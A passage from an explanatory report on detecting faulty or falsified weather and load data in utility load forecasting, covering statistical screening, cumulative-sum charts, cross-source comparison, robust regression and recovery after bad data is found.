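The next check is for missing hours. An ordinary year has 8,760 hours, but a file with that many rows may still contain filled gaps, often with a straight line between the readings on either side. Suppose a station reads 31 °C at noon and 32 °C at 6 p.m. but fails in between, when the temperature reaches 35 °C. The filled values never exceed 32 °C, so the history pairs the day's highest load with a temperature about 3 °C too low. A utility can find such lines by searching for consecutive hours in which the temperature changes by exactly the same amount each hour. It can find copied weather, like the repeated years in the Erbil dataset, by searching for identical 24-hour sequences on different dates.

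Frozen values take more judgement to screen. *A Load-Based Temperature Prediction Model for Anomaly Detection* (Sobhani, 2017) reports New England temperatures that stayed flat for a couple of hours and calls this impossible. That seems too strict, because a reading rounded to the nearest degree can easily stay the same for three hours on a damp, overcast night. A utility could limit how long each station's readings may stay flat, based on the longest flat runs in years of data it trusts, and use a shorter limit for clear afternoons.

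### Comparing sources with different origins

The utility should compare sources whose paths in the tracing diagram stay separate as far upstream as possible. ERA5 is convenient because it has no gaps, but it isn't fully independent of any station whose readings it assimilated.

Even accurate sources differ because of height, surroundings and grid size. The utility therefore calculates the normal difference between two sources for each month and hour, subtracts it, and tests what remains. The median over several years is a good choice for this because one bad summer will hardly change it. When two sources disagree, a third can help show which is wrong.

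A common rule flags any remaining difference larger than three standard deviations. Checking ISO New England's 23 stations every hour means 23 × 8,760 = 201,480 tests a year. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 0.27% will exceed the limit by chance, so there would be about 544 false alarms a year even if every reading were correct. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take an analyst about 90 hours.

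Analysts dismissing genuine alarms is probably a bigger problem than the time they spend checking alarms. If 20 readings in the year are false and the rule catches 15 of them, fewer than 3% of the alarms are genuine. An analyst who has dismissed 40 in a row is likely to dismiss the next one, even if it is genuine.

Real weather causes more false alarms, because a cold front can reach one station an hour before another and make two correct readings differ widely. The same rule gives about 2,360 false alarms under a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard model for data with occasional extreme values.

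There are several ways to reduce the number. These figures again assume a normal distribution.

| Rule | False alarms a year | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hour beyond 3 standard deviations | 544 | Small errors |
| One hour beyond 4 standard deviations | 13 | Small and medium errors |
| Two hours running beyond 3, if hours are independent | 1 or 2 | Short spikes, such as the ones in Paris |
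| Daily average beyond 3 standard deviations | 23 | Errors that last only a few hours |

The third figure is too optimistic because a difference at two o'clock usually persists at three. Grouping alarms that occur together also helps. If nine stations trigger an alarm as a front passes, the analyst has one event to review.

### Small errors that last

None of these rules is much good at finding a small, steady bias. Suppose the daily difference between two sources has a standard deviation of 1 °C, and one source starts to run 0.5 °C too warm. No single day looks odd, but the average of n independent days has a standard error of 1/√n, so the shift reaches three standard errors when

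n = (3 × 1 / 0.5)² = 36 days

Successive days usually aren't independent, because the weather pattern behind today's difference often lasts until tomorrow. If the correlation is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day, the variance of the average is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times what it would be for independent days, so the shift takes about 108 days to reach the limit.

Reliable detection takes even longer, because after 36 days the average is as likely to be below the limit as above it. For a 98% chance of detection, the shift has to reach five standard errors, which takes 100 independent days or about 300 correlated ones.

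Factories have the same problem with machines that drift, and quality engineers deal with it by adding up the deviations. In a cumulative-sum chart, each day's difference d, measured in standard deviations, updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + d − 0.5)

Ordinary differences average zero, so subtracting 0.5 keeps pulling the total back down. The method raises an alarm when the total passes 5, and a second total tracks shifts in the other direction. A statistics textbook's *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares this method's average wait for an alarm with that of a plain three-standard-deviation rule.

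| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Plain rule | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (a false alarm) | 370 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 | 155 days | 38 days |
| 1 | 44 days | 10 days |
| 3 | 2.0 days | 2.6 days |

The cumulative sum finds the 0.5 °C bias four times as fast as the plain rule and gives fewer false alarms. The plain rule is slightly faster for large errors, so it makes sense to run both. The waiting times assume independent, normally distributed differences, and results on real data will be worse. In a simulation by the statistical software company SigmaXL, skewed and heavy-tailed data made false alarms 2.3 times as frequent on a similar chart.

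An attacker who kept the temperature error at 0.5 °C could therefore go unnoticed for one to three months, and perhaps longer. In the invented region where load rises by 300 MW per degree, each day's forecast would be off by 150 MW, which is well within ordinary error. Altering the training history would also have a small effect. If every hot day in the history were recorded as 0.5 °C too warm, the refitted model's forecast for a 36 °C day would be 171 MW too low. If one hot day in ten were affected, the forecast would be 19 MW too low.

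A larger error on a few days is more dangerous. A forecast that is 2 °C too warm is only two standard deviations from the other source, so it would pass the plain rule on about 84% of days, and it would add 600 MW to the load forecast. Averaging over many days doesn't protect against a single bad one, so that protection has to come from limits on the live forecast and from reserves. Averaging also dilutes errors confined to the hottest weather, since a 0.5 °C bias on the 15 hottest days changes the year's average by only 0.02 °C. The utility should run the comparison separately for very hot and very cold days, although at 15 days a year it needs more than two summers to collect 36 hot days.

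### Comparing temperature with the utility's own load

A utility can check weather history against its own meter data, which is independent of every weather vendor. If the recorded temperature is 36 °C but customers used as much power as they normally do on a 30 °C day, the recorded temperature may be wrong.

Sobhani reversed the usual load model to predict temperature from load, hour, weekday and month. Load is high in both cold and hot weather, so the same load can occur at two very different temperatures. The method fits one regression for colder conditions and another for warmer ones, and selects between them using the average temperature for each month and hour. On data from a 2014 forecasting competition, the basic version had an average error of 2.74 °F. Adding the loads from the three hours before and after cut this to 2.37 °F, or about 1.3 °C. Later loads are already known in stored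 history, and they presumably help because buildings take time to warm up.

The method flags a record when its prediction error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, apparently one standard deviation. To test this, Sobhani falsified randomly chosen hours in two years of temperatures, multiplying each by between 1.05 and 1.40, and then used the data to forecast the following year's load. These are five of the 32 combinations:

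| Hours falsified | Temperature raised by | False records missed | Good records flagged | Load MAPE before removal | Load MAPE after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 80% | 6% | 6.07% | 6.06% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 5% | 6.43% | 6.18% |
| 10% | 40% | 4% | 2% | 7.49% | 6.12% |
| 40% | 10% | 57% | 3% | 7.88% | 7.00% |
| 40% | 40% | 28% | under 1% | 10.63% | 8.24% |

Removing the flagged records improved the load forecast in all 32 combinations. But the largest changes were implausible in hot weather. Raising 90 °F by 40% gives 126 °F, which a range check would reject in most places. Raising it by 5% gives 94.5 °F, which is far more believable, and the method missed four in five of these errors. It also missed more when more of the history was false, because the model used to detect false records was fitted partly to those records.

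On real records the benefit nearly disappeared. Sobhani paired eight New England load zones with seven weather stations, cleaned the data for 2014 and 2015, and forecast load for 2016. By Sobhani's count, cleaning helped in 32 of the 56 pairings, by about 1% on average. That average seems to cover only the pairings that improved, because the MAPE over all 56 fell only from 4.77% to 4.76%. Sobhani plausibly suggests that the original data was already good, but the method still flagged 3% to 8% of hours.

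A high share of flagged hours may only mean that a weather station doesn't represent the place where customers live. Sobhani also concluded that the Burlington station had poor data, because it had the highest share of flagged hours in most zones. But Burlington is in Vermont, far from the other zones, and when Sobhani paired it with Vermont's own load, it had the lowest share of the seven stations.

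The later journal article by Sobhani and colleagues also reports better load forecasts on both datasets after removing flagged records. The method seems sound, particularly for large errors in hot or cold weather. It is weak on mild days, when load barely responds to temperature, and when something else changes load, such as a holiday or a cloud over thousands of solar panels. It also cannot find a bias that runs through the whole temperature history.

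The load data can be false too. Yue, Hong and Wang (2019) warn in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting* that a coordinated attack by a sophisticated adversary can defeat existing detection methods. An attacker who could alter both temperature and load data could make the false values consistent with each other.

### Comparing neighbouring zones

Dezvarei and colleagues hoped to find relationships that an attacker would have to preserve, just as measurements on a power line have to obey the laws of electricity. Their 2022 test of neighbouring zones' load forecasts, described earlier, used two regression models for the West and Far West zones of Texas in summer 2020. They added random noise with a standard deviation of one degree to the West temperatures.

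The noise changed the measures of similarity, but differences between the models changed them about as much. The noise raised one measure, based on the correlation between the two zones' forecasts, by about 5% in the more detailed model. Switching from the simpler model to the detailed one, with no false data, lowered it by 16%, so a utility that improved its load model could trigger the alarm.

Random noise is also an easy falsification to detect this way. Adding the same 2 °C to every West temperature would raise the simpler model's forecast by the same amount in every hour and leave the correlation unchanged. The test covered only two zones, one summer and one kind of noise, so it is weak evidence that the idea works. Comparing the temperatures themselves, or each zone's temperature with its load, looks more promising.

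### Betting prices as an outside check

Betting markets offer another comparison for daily high temperatures. Kalshi sells contracts that pay $1 if the high falls within a given range, so a price of 50 cents implies a probability of about 50%. If traders price 86–87 °F at 25 cents, 88–89 °F at 50 cents and 90–91 °F at 25 cents, the implied forecast is 88.5 °F.

Crosier's September 2026 study compared these implied forecasts with six public ones over 7,590 days of data from seven American cities. The market's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 2.44 °F an hour after trading opened on the previous day. That was about 10% lower than the National Blend's error, but only 3% lower than the error of a weighted combination of all six public forecasts.

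A utility that already blends several good forecasts would therefore gain little accuracy. The lead over the National Blend was smallest between July and October, at 1% to 4%, and it disappeared in Miami. Crosier excluded the 14% of observations with the thinnest or least consistent prices. With those included, the lead over the combination fell to about 2% at the opening hour and was too small to distinguish from chance by the final morning.

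Screening depends more on whether a false forecast would stand out. The market and the National Blend typically disagreed by about 1.5 °F, so a vendor forecast 9 °F (5 °C) too high would be obvious, but a bias of 1 °F would be invisible on any single day. Old market prices could help check archived forecasts in the same way, since they record what traders expected on a particular day.

The contracts cover only the daily high, so they provide no information about humidity or the temperature at seven in the evening. The weather stations also have to match. Philadelphia's contracts used the airport that PJM uses for its PECO zone, but Chicago's used Midway, while PJM uses O'Hare. Crosier's data ends before Kalshi's August 2026 change of settlement source, so the results may not carry over.

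The market isn't fully independent either. Traders can read the public forecasts, although prices hardly moved when the National Blend issued an update. A more serious problem is that contracts pay according to what the official source reports. If a thermometer always reads 2 °F too warm, traders will learn to expect it, and the price will match the faulty reading. Somebody who planned to heat the thermometer might also bet on the false reading and push the price towards it.

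Thin trading is another concern. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's forecasts were generally accurate but did worse for individual House districts, where the markets ran for only six days and attracted little money. A utility could reasonably use a busy temperature market to decide whether a suspicious forecast needs another look, but not to approve one.

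### Training methods that limit bad records

Some bad records will pass every check. Robust training methods limit the damage by removing the records that fit worst, giving them less weight, or capping their influence.

The weighting method by Luo and colleagues shows how much good data this can cost. It gives each record this weight:

weight = e^(−u), where u = |record's error − median error| / typical value of that difference

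Errors here are absolute distances from the preliminary fit, and the typical value is also a median, so half of all records have a u above 1 and a weight below 0.37, even if the data is perfect. If the errors are normally distributed, a genuine record two standard deviations from the fit gets a weight of about 0.04. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some good records lose weight because the function falls so quickly.

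A related problem is swamping, in which bad records pull the first fit so far off that good records look like outliers. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* tries to avoid this by shrinking large errors instead of deleting the records. With a threshold of 500 MW, a 1,000 MW miss counts as 500²/1,000 = 250 MW, and a 5,000 MW miss counts as 50 MW. On uncorrupted New England data, the method forecast load about as well as ordinary regression, with an average MAPE of 4.1%. So robustness need not reduce average accuracy much, although the paper is an unfinished draft.

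Trimming removes suspect records entirely, so the forecaster must decide how many to remove. Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression*, first estimate what share of the data is bad and then trim accordingly, which did better than standard robust regression in their tests. VandenHeuvel, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks*, also found that settings chosen from the data did much better than fixed ones. They describe the main difficulty as removing as many outliers as possible while keeping enough clean data.

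The records that screening is most likely to discard are often the most valuable to a utility. Suppose load in the invented region rises by 300 MW per degree up to 34 °C, but by 450 MW per degree above that, because people who seldom use their air conditioners turn them on. A 38 °C day then needs 14,200 + 4 × 450 = 16,000 MW, but a straight line fitted to ordinary days predicts 15,400 MW. If the line's errors normally have a standard deviation of 200 MW, the few 38 °C days lie three standard deviations above it, and a robust method may discard them. The model will then forecast 600 MW too little on the next 38 °C day.

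A robust method should therefore flag extreme days for checking, and the utility should keep every flagged day that a source with a different origin confirms.

Fitting both ordinary and robust versions of the model is also worthwhile. If the two agree at the 50 hours of highest load, bad records probably aren't doing much harm there, unless there are enough of them to distort both. If they differ by 400 MW, someone should check the records responsible. Capping the total weight of any one summer or source would also limit the damage from a long run of errors that can't be detected from any single record.

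### Recovering from bad data

When a feed looks wrong, the utility should quarantine it before finding out why. The utility should keep the feed out of the live forecast, any automatic bias correction and the training copy, but save the raw files because they are evidence and may turn out to be correct.

The utility then switches to a weather source with a different origin. The replacement may read warmer or cooler than the old feed, so the utility should adjust it by the usual difference between the two, measured before the trouble began. If no replacement exists, a model that uses only past load and the calendar can fill in for a few days.

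Finding the affected period is harder because the error usually began before the alarm. In the textbook chapter's example, the average shifts at the 8th observation and the cumulative sum raises an alarm at the 12th. The sum had been above zero since the 2nd observation, so counting back to the last zero would date the shift six observations too early. The quarantined period should therefore be generous. Stored forecasts, hashes and vendor notices may narrow it later.

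Suppose a feed began to run 0.5 °C too warm on 3 June, and the chart raised an alarm on 11 July. The utility had refitted its load model on 1 July, using the June data. If it kept a copy of the version it fitted in April, it can go back to that version at once. It then takes the last archive it trusts, replaces the temperatures from mid-May onwards with adjusted values from the other source, and refits. The load data for those weeks can stay, since the meters were working correctly. If there are no replacement temperatures, the utility can leave those weeks out.

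Before the new model goes live, the utility should run all three versions on the same days, using archived weather forecasts, and compare their predictions at the hours of highest load. *Short Term Ex-ante Load Forecasting* (Li, 2022), a study of a medium-sized American utility, found that choosing models by their performance with real temperature forecasts made load forecasts 2.4% more accurate than choosing them by their performance with actual weather. A model trained on temperatures that were too warm predicts too little load in hot weather, so the refitted version should predict slightly more than the July one. If it predicts less, there may be another fault.

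Researchers are also developing machine unlearning, which removes the influence of bad records from a trained model. *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes an unlearning algorithm for load forecasting, by Wangkun Xu and others, that is meant to preserve the model's performance. Most utilities can refit their own load model in minutes or hours, and a full refit leaves less doubt about whether the bad data still affects it. The technique in *Delta-Influence* (2024) might be more useful for finding the bad records. It can trace as little as one bad output back to the training records responsible, so that the user can retrain without them. The paper doesn't report a test on load forecasts.

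The utility should alert everyone who relies on the forecast early, including the control room, the grid operator and anyone who uses it to buy power. The first message can give just the affected zone, the likely direction of the error and the replacement source. The vendor needs the exact times and values of the bad data, because its other customers may have received it too. If the fault seems to lie at an official station, the utility should also tell the weather service.

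A repaired feed deserves closer monitoring for a while. Quality engineers do this by starting the cumulative sum halfway to the alarm level instead of at zero. According to the textbook chapter, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.
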